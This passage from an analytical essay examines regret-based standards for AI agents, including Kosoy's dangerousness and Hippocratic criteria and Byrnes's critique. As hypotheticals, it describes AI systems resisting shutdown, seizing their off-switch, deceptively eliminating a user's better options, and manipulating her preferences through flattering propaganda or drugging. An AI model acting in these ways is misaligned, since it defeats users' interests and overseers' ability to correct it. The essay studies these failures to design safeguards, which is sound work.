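A more general reply is to idealise the adviser less. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to advisers who know everything, and that Rosati might accept an adviser who knows all that the person is capable of knowing. Rosati describes ordinary good conditions for judgement, in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Murphy (1999) suggests that a theory that requires less information might escape both Rosati's and Sobel's criticisms.

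Using a modest comparator, one who knows only what anyone could have known at the time, also makes measured regret depend less on luck. A homeowner with only that knowledge would still buy insurance, so she doesn't count as regretting it when her house survives. But this measure leaves out harms that nobody could have foreseen, such as an unknown side effect of a new drug.

Rosati's argument about authority is a stronger objection to the later-self test than to the informed-choice test, because the later self's feelings have changed. The informed-choice test avoids this objection only if the earlier self learns no more than a few facts. If Sobel is right that facts alone can't convey what a life is like, the earlier self also needs memories of living it, and those bring her close to being the later self.

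### Glad whichever way she chooses

People often decide by asking what they will be glad to have done. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with a harmless example in which she stays in to work on a paper instead of seeing a film because she knows she'll be glad tomorrow that she did. She then considers parents who reason the same way about Stevie, their deaf baby. A cochlear implant would let him understand speech and learn to talk. The parents have deaf friends whose characters have been shaped by deafness and who wouldn't want to have been cured. They expect that, without the implant, Stevie will grow up to be a happy deaf adult, and that they will love him as he is and won't wish he had become someone else, so they conclude that they shouldn't give him the implant.

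The inference relies on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will reasonably prefer it in the future and that she will be in no worse a position to judge then. Harman rejects the principle, though she accepts that the parents' later preference would be reasonable and wouldn't rest on misleading evidence. Over the twenty years, the parents come to love their son as the adult he has become. They can reasonably prefer the son they know, even if another life would have been better for him and for them. When he is a baby, they don't yet love him as that adult, so his future character gives them no reason to refuse the implant.

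Harman assumes that being deaf is worse than hearing, which she admits is controversial. Many deaf advocates reject this assumption and see attempts to cure deafness as devaluing them. But her case against the principle requires only that the parents aren't obliged to prefer leaving Stevie deaf. Another of her examples avoids the dispute about disability. If a fourteen-year-old has a baby, she will love the child and be glad she had it, but that is no reason for her to conceive now. Bioethics Today's *The Impossibility of Regret* quotes the philosopher Wallace making the similar point that people can be glad of a disability they have lived with and still choose for their children not to have it.

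Harman's example of joining the Army Reserves shows most simply what goes wrong when an agent measures regret in this way. A woman likes her laziness and her habit of challenging authority. Joining would make her tough and respectful, and she would come to value both traits. Suppose the two options have these scores:

| Who judges | Joining | Not joining |
|---|---|---|
| Present self, informed of the outcomes | 4 | 7 |
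| Later self who joined | 9 | 3 |
| Later self who didn't join | 4 | 7 |

Judged by her informed present self, joining has a regret of 3 and not joining has none. Under the later-self test, the regret of option $a$ is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\text{later}}(a) = \max_b u_a(b) - u_a(a),$$

where $u_a$ scores the options by the values she has after choosing $a$. Each later self prefers her own life, so both regrets are zero. The woman's choice also determines who judges it. This resembles the commuter's loss of her bicycle, which lowered the comparator, except that here ordinary life does the work and nobody is steering her.

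An agent that recommends whichever option the person would be more strongly glad of can give bad advice, as an example from Harman shows. Mary has four children and can barely make ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, but she would love the child and find the thought of its not existing unbearable. If she has no more children, she will be only mildly glad that she was prudent. The agent would therefore advise her to have the fifth child.

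For Harman, being glad later is usually evidence that a choice was good, as in the example of the paper. It stops supporting the choice when the gladness is unreasonable or comes from misleading information or love for a particular person, or when the person can't identify with who she would otherwise have become. Harman's cases don't refute the narrower principle that a person should take an option if she would reasonably be glad of taking it and would reasonably regret not taking it. That principle would fail if people could reasonably regret the best choice because of some aversion it gave them. Harman considers torture as a possible example, finds it unconvincing, and leaves the question open.

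The later-self test may be reliable where both later selves favour the same option, as they probably do for most purchases. A developer could try to extend it to cases where they disagree by discarding verdicts that come from love or a changed character, but would then be deciding which of a person's attitudes count. *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* describes this sorting as especially difficult for theories that treat the individual's own perspective as decisive.

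Harman's argument is a much weaker objection to the informed-choice test. Stevie's parents can learn what their lives would be like with a deaf son while still judging as the parents of a baby. The test has the same problem only if the simulation also gives them the experience of loving him for twenty years.

### Experiences that change what a person values

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when it changes what a person cares about and she can't know what it is like until she has it. Paul's standard example is becoming a parent, which IAI's *Choosing the self we want to be* also treats as a paradigm of a big, irreversible decision. In the usual picture of rational choice, a person assigns a value to each outcome according to what it would be like for her. Paul argues that she can't do this for an experience she can't imagine, and suggests that she decide instead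 by asking whether she wants to discover what the new life is like.

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, replies that pregnancy and parenthood can be imagined, and that even if they couldn't, a woman could rely on what others report about their value. She also considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses, because they are glad their children exist and take this to show that having them was the better choice. An AI system that learned about parenthood from parents' accounts could make the same mistake, and collecting more accounts wouldn't correct it.

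The difficulty of imagining a new life mostly affects the informed-choice test, since the earlier self needs to understand what she is told. Better descriptions of that life can reduce this problem. The change in values mostly affects the later-self test and looks harder to fix, because an agent can't determine from facts about the new life whether to judge it by her old values or her new ones.

The informed-choice test always uses the person's old values, which makes it conservative. Under this test, joining the monastery counted as a regretted choice, even if the young man would have been right to come to love the life there. Beaulieu's point about ideals helps if the young man already hopes to become more devout.

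### No single way to improve a person

A developer who settles on the earlier self still has to decide how to make her better informed or more capable, and participants in online forums on AI alignment have often pointed out that there is no uniquely correct way to do this. *The self-unalignment problem* uses a simple model to explain one reason. In this model, a person consists of several parts with different wants, a shared picture of the world, and a procedure that turns the wants into actions. Extra thinking power may strengthen some parts more than others or change the procedure, and the result depends on which of these happens.

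In one of its examples, a man asks an AI assistant to choose a holiday for him and his partner. The assistant simulates years of his reflection and concludes that he stays with her only because he is afraid of living alone. He currently wants a pleasant hotel, but after those years of reflection he would want to break up, and a dreadful hotel would bring that about sooner. Either version of him could serve as the comparator, and the same booking would have low regret against one and high regret against the other.

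The order of the steps can matter as well. *CEV*, an online essay about Yudkowsky's proposal, suggests finding out what people jointly want before extrapolating it, because agreement becomes harder the further one extrapolates. Extrapolation also has no obvious stopping point. Loeb (1995) worried that a person's judgement of her own good could keep changing as she learned more, and that limiting her to the science of her day would make her good depend on when she lived. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to solve an abstract puzzle about a simulated grid. It is hard to say how much of the scientist's education the hunter's adviser should have.

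Supporters of extrapolation reply that it can still rule out most bad options even when it has several possible results. Suppose a woman's better-informed self rates staying in her town 5 points below moving, and a version with more self-control rates it 2 points below. Both recommend moving, so a developer needn't choose between them. If a version who has heard more arguments rates moving 3 points below staying, the versions no longer agree. One reader of *Against utilitarianism* suggested that the two lives are then incomparable, which seems a sensible thing for an agent to report. An agent whose training requires a single number for regret can't report incomparability without an added rule for combining the versions.

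The person's own standards could guide the improvement, but they may not settle on a single result. According to Arbital, the extrapolation should respect the conditions under which she would accept that an argument was valid, so a pattern of lights that hacked her brain wouldn't count as persuading her. However, *The self-unalignment problem* points out that people's wishes about how to reflect can conflict too, and that there may be many stable ways to resolve the conflict.

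*Against utilitarianism* quotes David Enoch, who asks why anyone should idealise a person's responses at all. Keeping a watch's batteries charged makes sense because the watch tracks the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. But if a person's responses make things good for her, there is no independent fact for improved responses to track more accurately. A defender can answer that most people want their choices to be informed, which gives a reason to supply facts. It gives much less reason to supply a new temperament or a thousand years of reflection.

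The lack of a single correct idealisation is a bigger problem for the informed-choice test than for the later-self test, because someone has to decide what the earlier self should learn and how. Under the later-self test, living through the outcome determines what she learns. The game tree also gives each possible later self a probability, which the test can use to weight them, though being more likely doesn't make a later self a better judge.

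### Corruption before anyone asks

Perhaps the person herself could decide which idealised version to trust, and when. In the discussion below *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), Shah suggested that real people could defer to idealised people if they thought that would be better. Wei Dai replied that real people might be corrupted before they could defer.

This can happen without manipulation. Suppose an honest official takes a post at 25 in a ministry where everyone accepts small bribes. By 35, he sees them as a normal way of looking after his friends. He knows all the facts and doesn't regret taking the post, so his choice passes the later-self test. At 25, he would have been horrified to learn how he would turn out, so the informed-choice test handles the case better, provided someone recorded his values before they changed. If the agent first meets him at 35, both tests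 would use his corrupted values.

Wei Dai could see only one remedy, which was to give an AI system the final goal of deferring to idealised people as soon as it could work out what they would want. Shah agreed that this might solve the problem, and thought it unclear whether a system without such a goal could solve it. But someone must choose the right idealisation in advance. If they choose badly, a system that discounts the views of real people because they may be corrupt has little reason to accept those people's corrections.

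Fixing the standard early also protects a person's immature or mistaken values. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) discusses the choice between past and present values in people with dementia, who may stop caring about things that once mattered to them. Carers may feel bound by those former values, although people don't ordinarily consult what someone used to care about when deciding what is best for him now. The official's values at 25 look like a better guide than his values at 35, but the earlier values look like the worse guide for a man who was a bigot at 25 and has since learned better. An agent can't distinguish these cases by the dates alone.

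## Can the standard be an ideal agent with the person's own beliefs and goals?

A developer who can't settle how to improve a person could leave the person's beliefs and goals alone and idealise only how the person acts on them. The comparator would then be an agent with the same beliefs and goals that always chooses the best course of action given them. Kosoy uses this comparator in *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, a series of research notes, and calls the AI's shortfall against it subjective regret. She is an independent researcher who hopes to develop a mathematical theory of agents that would let people prove an AI system safe before they rely on it. Her comparator doesn't require the extra knowledge or better character that extrapolated volition would give a person.

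### The best plan by her own beliefs

Let $b$ stand for the user's beliefs and $u$ for what she wants. The subjective regret of the AI's policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\text{subj}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_b[u(\pi')] - \mathbb{E}_b[u(\pi)],$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over all the policies the AI could follow. Both terms use her probabilities.

Suppose a woman has a damp wall. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the cause is condensation, which calls for a fan, and a 20% chance that it is a leaking pipe. The right repair is worth 10 points to her and the wrong one is worth nothing. If the AI fits a fan straight away, as she would have done, she should expect 8 points. But she also believes that a moisture test would identify the cause. Testing takes 1 point off the total, so she should expect 9 points if the AI tests first. Fitting the fan straight away therefore has a subjective regret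 of 1 point. The ideal agent starts out knowing nothing that she doesn't, but it works out from her beliefs and goals that testing first is better.

Luck does not affect this measure. If there is no test and the AI fits the fan, its subjective regret is zero even if the pipe turns out to be leaking.

The ideal agent also shares her mistaken beliefs. Suppose she is 99% sure that a dowsing rod never fails to find a leak and gives a 1% chance that it is no better than a coin flip. The ideal agent will start by trusting the rod, and an AI that quietly ignores it will have positive regret even if it saves the wall. The ideal agent can stop trusting the rod later, because it updates her beliefs on what the AI observes, and one plainly wrong reading rules out a rod that never fails. But if she had given no probability to the rod being useless, the ideal agent would have no other hypothesis to turn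 to.

The AI has to find out what the user believes. In Kosoy's setting, dialogic reinforcement learning, it asks her questions as well as acting. Her beliefs must cover what would happen if the AI behaved in various ways, which is an unusual thing to have beliefs about. Kosoy handles this by treating the choice of the AI's policy as one of the user's own actions, as if she were choosing the program.

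### Users who change their minds

The formula assumes a single set of beliefs that changes only in response to evidence. People also change their minds for reasons that nobody can reconstruct. Kosoy calls such people "fickle users" and treats each one as a group of people.

A history is a record of everything the AI has done and observed so far. Each possible history is a separate player in a game, representing the user as she would be at that point. The player chooses the AI's next action and judges the outcome by the user's beliefs and reward function at that point. An equilibrium is a policy that no player could improve by changing only her own move.

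The Bellman error of a step is the value that the AI loses by that step alone, assuming that it follows the equilibrium afterwards. If $Q_h(a)$ is the value, to the user at history $h$, of taking action $a$ and then following the equilibrium, then

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\text{dyn}} = \sum_h \,[\max_a Q_h(a) - Q_h(a_h)],$$

where $a_h$ is what the AI actually did and the sum covers only the histories that really occur. For a user who updates her beliefs as probability theory requires, this comes to the same thing as subjective regret. If the best plan is worth 10, the AI's first step leaves at most 7 within reach, and its second leaves 5, the errors are 3 and 2, and their sum is the full shortfall of 5.

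The sum behaves differently when the players disagree. On Sunday evening, a man wants to run before work, and he scores running at 10 and sleeping in at 4. By Monday morning, he scores running at 3 and sleeping in at 6. The AI can ask a friend to make him run, which can't be undone and takes 1 point off the score, or it can set an ordinary alarm and decide in the morning whether to let him sleep. In equilibrium, the AI would let him sleep, so by his evening scores the alarm is worth 4 and the friend is worth 9.

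| What the AI does | Evening error | Morning error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the friend | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sets the alarm, lets him sleep | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Sets the alarm, rings until he runs | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The last row has the most regret, even though his evening self would have been delighted with the result. Each version of him judges only the step the AI takes while he is that version. This rule addresses the conflict between earlier and later selves, but it favours an earlier self who gets the chance to limit the later one's options.

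This standard also gives the young man who might enter a monastery some say in how far the ideal agent trusts his older self. If he expects to judge better at forty, the agent will try to keep both lives open to him. It has less reason to do so if he expects only to get used to whichever life he chose.

Relying on present beliefs has another advantage over simulating hindsight. Kosoy points out that when an AI predicts the verdict a person would reach after years of thought, it may be predicting a future in which a hostile AI has taken over and is dictating that verdict. A user who knows about this danger already distrusts such verdicts, so an ideal agent with her beliefs would too.

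### Finding out what one wants

Each player has her own reward function, and a user may be unsure of hers. Kosoy can therefore distinguish an improvement in a person's beliefs about her reward function from a change in the function itself, even though the two look alike from outside. The equilibrium policy encourages better beliefs and avoids changes to the function.

For example, a woman doesn't know whether she would love living by the sea. She thinks it equally likely that living there is worth 10 to her or 0, and a house in town is worth 6. A week's holiday by the sea would tell her, but taking it would subtract 0.5 from the total. Taking the holiday and then choosing is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 = 7.5, so the AI should suggest it. Suppose the AI could instead show her months of flattering articles until she adored a cheap flat beside a motorway, which her present reward function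 scores at 2. She would then pick the flat and be thrilled with it. By her present values, showing her the articles has a Bellman error of 7.5 − 2 = 5.5, and her later enthusiasm doesn't reduce it.

This is a clear improvement on the later-self test, which the articles would have passed. But the woman will say she loves her new home in both cases, so the AI can't use her later statements to tell the cases apart. It has to rely on its assumptions about how people's values change and on what she believed about herself beforehand. The official who learned to take bribes is also still a problem if the AI first meets him at 35.

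### When the user is too complicated to model

Kosoy identifies a more serious failure, which occurs when the user's beliefs are too complex for the AI to represent accurately. The regret bound then guarantees nothing, because it depends on realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the AI can represent.

An AI in this position may have almost no doubt. Suppose it can represent only two hypotheses about the woman with the damp wall: that she wants it dry whatever the work damages, and that she wants her house left alone. In fact she wants it dry unless the work would damage a mural her mother painted there. The first hypothesis gives each of her everyday choices a probability of 0.9, and the second gives each 0.5. After twenty such choices, an AI that began with even odds will favour the first by more than 100,000 to 1. It has learned only that the first hypothesis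 predicts her choices better than the second, but it may act as if the first were true and strip the plaster, destroying the mural.

A weak AI in this state would do little damage, and a very strong one might have modelled her properly. Kosoy worries about the range in between, where an AI is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but can't yet work out that it shouldn't. Kosoy describes the criterion as not robust to scaling down. This is awkward for a safety guarantee, because developers are likely to pass through that range on the way to stronger AI.

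### Doing no worse than a safe baseline

To repair this, she adds a second criterion that must hold at the same time. It requires only that the AI avoid catastrophe wherever a few basic assumptions hold, for example that some baseline policy is fairly safe, most questions are safe to ask, and the user's beliefs don't change too fast. It can't require the AI to approach the best possible result in every world, since no algorithm does that.

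Let $S$ be some event that the AI could observe. One imaginary agent follows the baseline until $S$ happens, and another follows the learning algorithm until $S$ happens. After $S$, both switch to the policy that is best by the user's beliefs. The S-dangerousness of the algorithm is

$$D_S = \mathrm{EU}(\text{baseline until } S) - \mathrm{EU}(\text{learning algorithm until } S),$$

where EU is expected utility. If $D_S$ is zero or negative, running the AI until $S$ was no worse than leaving things to the baseline.

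Suppose an AI takes over an old orchard for twenty years. The baseline is to tend the trees as the last gardener did, which earns 3 points a year. The AI would rather fell them, which brings in 8 points of timber in the first year and leaves pasture that earns 3 a year after that. Let $S$ be the arrival of a much better AI at the end of the first year. By the owner's beliefs, the best use of the orchard over the remaining nineteen years is worth 100, and the best use of the pasture is worth 60. Then

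$$D_S = (3 + 100) - (8 + 60) = 35.$$

An AI that pruned the trees badly, earning only 1 point in the first year but doing no lasting harm, would have a dangerousness of 103 − 101 = 2.

The event $S$ is included to protect opportunities that nobody is using yet. Without it, twenty years of the baseline would be worth 60 and twenty years of the AI's plan would be worth 8 + 19 × 3 = 65, so felling the trees would look 5 points better. The loss appears only when the calculation includes what someone more capable could have done with the orchard. For a fickle user, Kosoy replaces the difference in expected utility with a sum of Bellman errors, each judged by the user's beliefs and preferences at the time.

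Kosoy thinks an AI might satisfy this criterion even if it can't model the user fully. It could draw questions at random from a fixed collection, predict the user's answers and check them. If it were wrong about more than 1% of the collection, it would have less than a 5% chance of predicting 300 answers in a row correctly. This holds however complicated the user's mind is, provided the user's answers don't change much in the meantime. The AI could then take only actions that the checked answers show to be safe, and otherwise follow the baseline. Kosoy concedes that people may answer the same questions differently when the order changes, but expects that learning any one reasonable interpretation would be good enough.

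An AI that never departs from the baseline has a dangerousness of exactly zero but is useless. As she told Petillo in an interview, building an AI that isn't dangerous isn't enough, because a program that does nothing isn't dangerous either. The regret bound is meant to show that the AI is also good at pursuing the user's goals.

One reader thought the criterion was similar to attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises an AI for changing how well it could achieve other goals. Kosoy replied that the method is one way to modify a learning algorithm, whereas low dangerousness is a condition that any algorithm may or may not satisfy.

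### An attempt to shut the AI down

Kosoy connects low dangerousness with corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI doesn't resist when people try to correct it or switch it off. In her example, a user tries to shut the AI down, and the baseline is to comply. The AI could instead resist defensively, by preventing the shutdown without damaging anything permanently, or offensively, by doing something irreversible that makes the user stop trying.

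Suppose the user believes that each hour the AI stays on loses 1 point and that the irreversible act would lose 500. Two hours of defensive resistance then have a dangerousness of 2, and a week of it has a dangerousness of 168. If developers have proved that dangerousness stays below 3, the AI can stall for an hour or two at most, and it can't attack. Kosoy considers this approach much better than cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI tries to learn a reward function that only the person knows, because that method guarantees nothing when realizability fails.

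The argument assumes that the user's stated beliefs support the shutdown, so it may fail if the AI expects that one more argument would change her mind. Kosoy doubts the criterion in just this kind of case. She thinks the dangerousness bound looks infeasible if the AI has to expose a user to arguments and rebuttals to learn what the user really believes. The AI can become certain of how a user would answer a question, but it can't become certain that no rebuttal would change that answer.

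The owner of the orchard may say, as predicted, that she doesn't mind losing the oldest trees. She might change her mind if she learned that their roots hold the slope behind her house in place. Predicting 300 of her answers correctly shows that the AI can predict her answers to similar questions. It is little evidence that the AI can predict how she would respond to arguments she hasn't heard, and the number of possible arguments is unlimited.

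### Comparing the AI with the user on her own

In 2021 Kosoy proposed a related criterion, the Hippocratic principle, under which an AI shouldn't make things worse than they would be if the user handled them herself. The user's own beliefs again determine what counts as worse. In simplified notation, the principle requires that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\upsilon\sim\zeta}\left[\left(V^{\text{user}}_{\upsilon}(T) - V^{\text{AI}}_{\upsilon}(T)\right)^{+}\right] \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } T.$$

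Here $\upsilon$ is one way the world and the user might be, and $\zeta$ gives the AI's probabilities for these. $T$ is an event at which someone assesses the situation. One value is how good the user would expect the situation to be at $T$ if she had been in charge, and the other is how good she would expect it to be if the AI had been. The plus sign replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance.

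Because of the plus sign, a plan's possible gains don't offset its possible losses. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities, and the AI's plan would gain the user 10 points in one and lose her 4 in the other. The plan gains 3 points on average, but the left-hand side is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the plan fails if $\epsilon$ is below 2. For the same reason, an AI that obeys the principle won't resist being modified unless it can conclude with high confidence, and not just on average, that resisting is harmless.

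The AI is now compared with the user acting without its help, instead of with an ideal agent. It still tries to maximise what she wants, but it must do at least as well, by her own beliefs, as she would do alone. If she is deciding whether to switch on such an AI or keep looking for a better design, she can conclude that switching it on is at least as good by her own beliefs, because looking for a better design is one of the things she would do without it.

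Kosoy also outlined an algorithm to show that an AI could obey the principle and still be useful. The user works on a hard task and regularly reports how likely she thinks she is to succeed or fail, and how soon. The AI considers what she might do over a short period, and picks at random from the fraction $\varphi$ of those possibilities that would lead to her most hopeful reports. An AI that simply maximised her reported optimism might instead deceive or drug her. One reader's example is a cannabis brownie, which would make her more hopeful but less likely to succeed. If the user alone would go badly wrong in the period with probability $p$, Kosoy's AI does so with probability at most $p/\varphi$. A user who expects to fail eventually may still think she has only a 0.1% chance of failing within the hour. An AI that picks from the top tenth then has at most a 1% chance of disaster in that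 hour, and may do much better than she would in the other 99% of cases. It then repeats the process from a slightly better position.

Another reader worried that many small steps could lead the user to any outcome the AI chose. Kosoy answered that the AI does not aim at a distant outcome, since it chooses each step by the user's own report at the end of that step. The reader accepted this but noted that it makes the approach depend heavily on those reports.

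This approach avoids some of the trouble with rebuttals, because the AI only has to predict what the user will do and report over a short period. It still assumes that the AI can learn to predict those things well. Kosoy suggests elsewhere that, with enough computing power, a learning algorithm may be able to represent a human mind while the rest of the world remains far too complex. If so, this assumption is more reasonable than realizability for the whole world, though it is still a large one.

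### Can a regret bound prove that an AI is corrigible?

Kosoy often argues indirectly. For example, an AI that seized control of its own off-switch would score badly on a well-chosen objective, so proving that the AI scores well also proves that it won't seize the switch. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes can't point to a flaw in the logic, but it seems too easy to him, and he suspects that the difficult part of the problem has moved somewhere else.

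His main argument is that someone has to prove the bound for a particular algorithm. If some kind of advanced AI tends to develop goals that differ from its objective, a problem known as inner misalignment, then no one can prove in general that AIs of this kind score well. A proof could only cover versions that include a specific remedy, and it would have to discuss that remedy at length. The proofs of regret bounds published so far don't discuss any such remedy.

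Byrnes accepts that an algorithm that only adjusts its confidence in a list of hypotheses may have no goals that could go wrong, but he doubts that it could ever become capable enough. To predict whether a researcher's new idea will work, an AI must be able to come up with the idea itself. He thinks this requires a system that learns which thoughts are worth pursuing and makes plans to understand more. Such a system might work out that controlling its off-switch would help it keep learning. The danger would then arise while the AI was building the world model that the regret bound assumes.

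In reply, Kosoy claimed that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have regret that vanishes in the limit, on average over some natural set of starting assumptions. She thinks this is also true of deep learning, but that researchers don't yet know how to describe the right assumptions or how fast the regret shrinks. She also defended starting from generous assumptions about people and then weakening them. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) relied on a human adviser to keep the algorithm out of traps, and the later algorithm needs less from the human.

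She may well be right that such bounds exist, but that doesn't answer the whole objection. An AI could satisfy a bound that holds in the limit and still do a great deal of harm along the way. And until someone can describe the assumptions, nobody can check whether a given AI meets them. She told Petillo that there is still no good theory of why deep learning works. Byrnes offers a hunch about what capable AI will require, and says his confidence in it is low.

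Kosoy has a better reply on corrigibility. Designers want corrigibility as insurance against their own mistakes, but if they might have got the AI's goals wrong, they might have got its corrigibility wrong too. So they have to assume that some part of the design is sound. The Hippocratic principle explicitly assumes that the AI has some reliable information about what the user does and wants.

### Hypotheses with gaps, and fair persuasion

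Much of Kosoy's later mathematics aims to weaken realizability. Each hypothesis becomes a set of probability distributions rather than one complete description of the world, so it can leave some matters open. The agent judges a plan by its expected score under the worst distribution in the set. For example, a hypothesis might put the chance that a fan will dry the wall anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9. If a dry wall is worth 10 points, the fan's expected score could be as low as 6, so the agent would prefer a repair worth a certain 7. The comparator becomes the plan with the best worst-case expected score. The truth no longer has to match a hypothesis exactly, but it must still lie inside one of the sets. More recent work by Kosoy and her collaborators proves regret bounds for learners of this kind.

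Kosoy's notes also use regret to set a rule for the people who build AI. In a sketch of what a project with an aligned superintelligence should promise, her most important rule is that the project should not make anyone "predictably regret supporting the project or not opposing it". Because the rule covers only predictable regret, the builders are not blamed for bad luck. One reader objected that the rule would still allow a project to punish everyone who had failed to support it. Kosoy agreed that the rule should exclude threats.

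Another promise is that the AI will use superhuman persuasion only to argue validly for valid conclusions, and never against the interests of the person it persuades. This would rule out the flattering articles about the motorway flat. Keeping this promise wouldn't show that a user's answers would survive every valid argument, and it requires someone to know what her interests are. A reader asked how the AI should treat a North Korean soldier whom it could persuade either to flee, and probably end up in a bad job abroad, or to stay loyal and raise his children at home.

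## How can an agent lower measured regret without helping the person?

An agent can lower its regret by delivering more value or by reducing the value of the best alternative it is compared against. For example, a woman asks an AI agent to book her a holiday rental. Three are available: a lake house worth 10 points to her, a farmhouse worth 7, and a flat above a pub worth 4. The agent books the farmhouse, so its regret is 3. It then tells the owner of the lake house that she isn't interested, and the owner rents it to someone else. Measured against the options still available, the agent's regret is now 0, but the woman is no better off.

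This is a degenerate solution, meaning a way of scoring well on an objective that defeats its purpose. The agent could also persuade her that the lake house is worth only 7, never mention the lake house, or ask whether she is satisfied before she has seen the farmhouse. Even her death on the way to the farmhouse would prevent regret, because she would not be alive to feel it.

### Taking options away

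Developers can block the deletion of options by fixing the comparator before the agent acts. Let $V_0^*$ be the value of the best cottage available when the woman made her request. Then

$$\mathrm{Reg}_0(\pi) = V_0^* - V(\pi) = 10 - 7 = 3,$$

whatever happens to the lake house afterwards. The agent can't change $V_0^*$, so it can reduce its regret only by getting her something better.

The agent may also influence options that don't exist yet. An informal online essay on choice and regret describes three hypothetical people with the same tastes. The uneducated child of poor farmers takes over the family farm, which is worth 100 points to him, while his best option was worth 110. A farmers' child with some education becomes a clerk, worth 150, but could have been a lawyer, worth 200. A child of professionals becomes a software developer, worth 300, and might conceivably have run a spaceship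 company, worth 1,000. Their regrets are 10, 50 and 700, so the person with the best life also has the most regret.

Suppose an agent has to decide whether to pay for a farm child's schooling. Without it, she will farm. With it, she will become a clerk. If the agent compares her life only with the options she ends up with, her regret is 10 without schooling and 50 with it, so the agent keeps her out of school. If the comparator is fixed before the decision, it includes the legal career that schooling makes possible. Her regret is then 100 without schooling and 50 with it, so the agent pays.

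People sometimes restrict their own options in the same way. One reader of the essay thought this might explain why some people sabotage themselves or avoid trying new things. Restricting one's options can make sense if comparing oneself with what might have been is painful enough. If each point of regret lowers happiness by 0.3 points, the developer's 300 points fall to 90, while the farmer's 100 fall only to 97. But that is a reason to include the unhappiness in each life's value, and an agent that maximised that value would already account for it.

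Fixing the comparator causes a problem when somebody learns something new. Suppose someone discovers before the booking that the lake house is full of black mould and is really worth 2. Its old score is still 10, so an agent that minimises regret against the old scores will book it. A better rule fixes the list of options but updates their scores when new facts emerge, which gives the farmhouse a regret of 0. But the agent may be the one who reports the mould, so someone has to check that the mould exists. Otherwise, the agent can make any option look bad.

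Bad luck is less of a problem. If a storm floods the lake house before anyone can book it, a comparator of 10 makes the agent look worse than it deserves, but it doesn't distort the agent's choice because it adds the same amount to the regret of every remaining option.

### Comparators that are easy to match

If developers choose a comparator that ignores good options, an agent can have low measured regret without removing those options. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) proposes altruistic regret for an AI that repeatedly works with a partner whose preferences are private. It counts the partner's losses instead of the AI's own, which seems to be what an assistant should care about.

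The comparator comes from game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only her own strategy. Loftin and colleagues keep the efficient equilibria, those for which no other equilibrium is better for both players, and use the one that is worst for the partner. If it would pay her $g$ in each round, and she actually receives $g_t$ in round $t$, the AI's altruistic regret over $T$ rounds is

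$$R^{\text{alt}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (g - g_t).$$

How demanding this is depends on the game. Suppose both players get 2 points if they both choose A, 1 point if they both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Choosing A together is the only efficient equilibrium, so $g$ is 2, the most the partner could get. If the AI and its partner settle on B, the AI has a regret of 1 per round.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard is much lower. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, so $g$ is 1. If an AI defects in every round and its partner defends herself by doing the same, the AI's altruistic regret is zero, although she would get twice as much if they both cooperated.

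An AI can also have no altruistic regret while always getting its own way. Suppose that a morning meeting is worth 3 points to the partner and 1 to the AI, an afternoon meeting is worth 1 to her and 3 to the AI, and failing to agree is worth nothing to either. Both times are efficient equilibria, so the comparator is the afternoon, the worse of the two for her. An AI that insists on the afternoon every day for years therefore has no altruistic regret, even though she gets 1 point per meeting and would average 2 if they took turns.

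Loftin and colleagues use the worst efficient equilibrium because they want the AI to cooperate about as well as members of some human population cooperate with each other. They assume that any two members do about as well as they would in some efficient equilibrium, without assuming which one. The worst of these is therefore the most a newcomer can count on, so it is a sensible minimum for a colleague with its own interests, but a poor target for an assistant meant to act on the person's behalf.

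Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025) apply the measure to AI assistants in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*. They imagine Alice, a team leader who spends weeks teaching an assistant to treat her colleagues considerately. The assistant stays curt and allocates work unfairly, her team stops telling it about their constraints, and she eventually stops using it.

The paper's proposed AI copies human behaviour only at first, for long enough to learn what the partner wants. It then commits to a strategy to which her best reply gives her about the same payoff as before. The paper describes this as trying to "coerce" the partner, and the strategy relies on her adapting to whatever the AI does. Committing early greatly reduces the data needed. With $N$ possible actions and $\tilde{T}$ rounds of copying, the bound on the copying error contains the factor $N^{2(\tilde{T}+1)}$, which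 for two actions is 4,096 after five rounds and about 4 million after ten.

In the proof, the pressure on the partner does her little harm because the payoffs are fixed. Outside the proof, an AI might be able to change the game. If it could remove option A from the matching game, $g$ would fall from 2 to 1, and the regret of an AI that played B with her would fall from 1 per round to 0. Alice at least has some protection, because she can stop using the assistant.

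### Changing what the person wants

The agent could also leave the lake house on the market and talk at length about midges until the woman thinks the house is worth only 7. Booking the farmhouse then produces no regret under her new preferences. To prevent this, developers have to hold her preferences fixed as well as her options.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use regret to define this kind of interference. As in *Normative assumptions*, a person consists of a reward function $R$ and a planner. The agent can leave her behaviour alone or replace it with whatever would best serve some other reward function. They have in mind anything from manipulative propaganda to coercive brain surgery. Let $V_R(a)$ be the value, by her own reward function, of how she behaves after the agent takes action $a$. The regret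 of that action is

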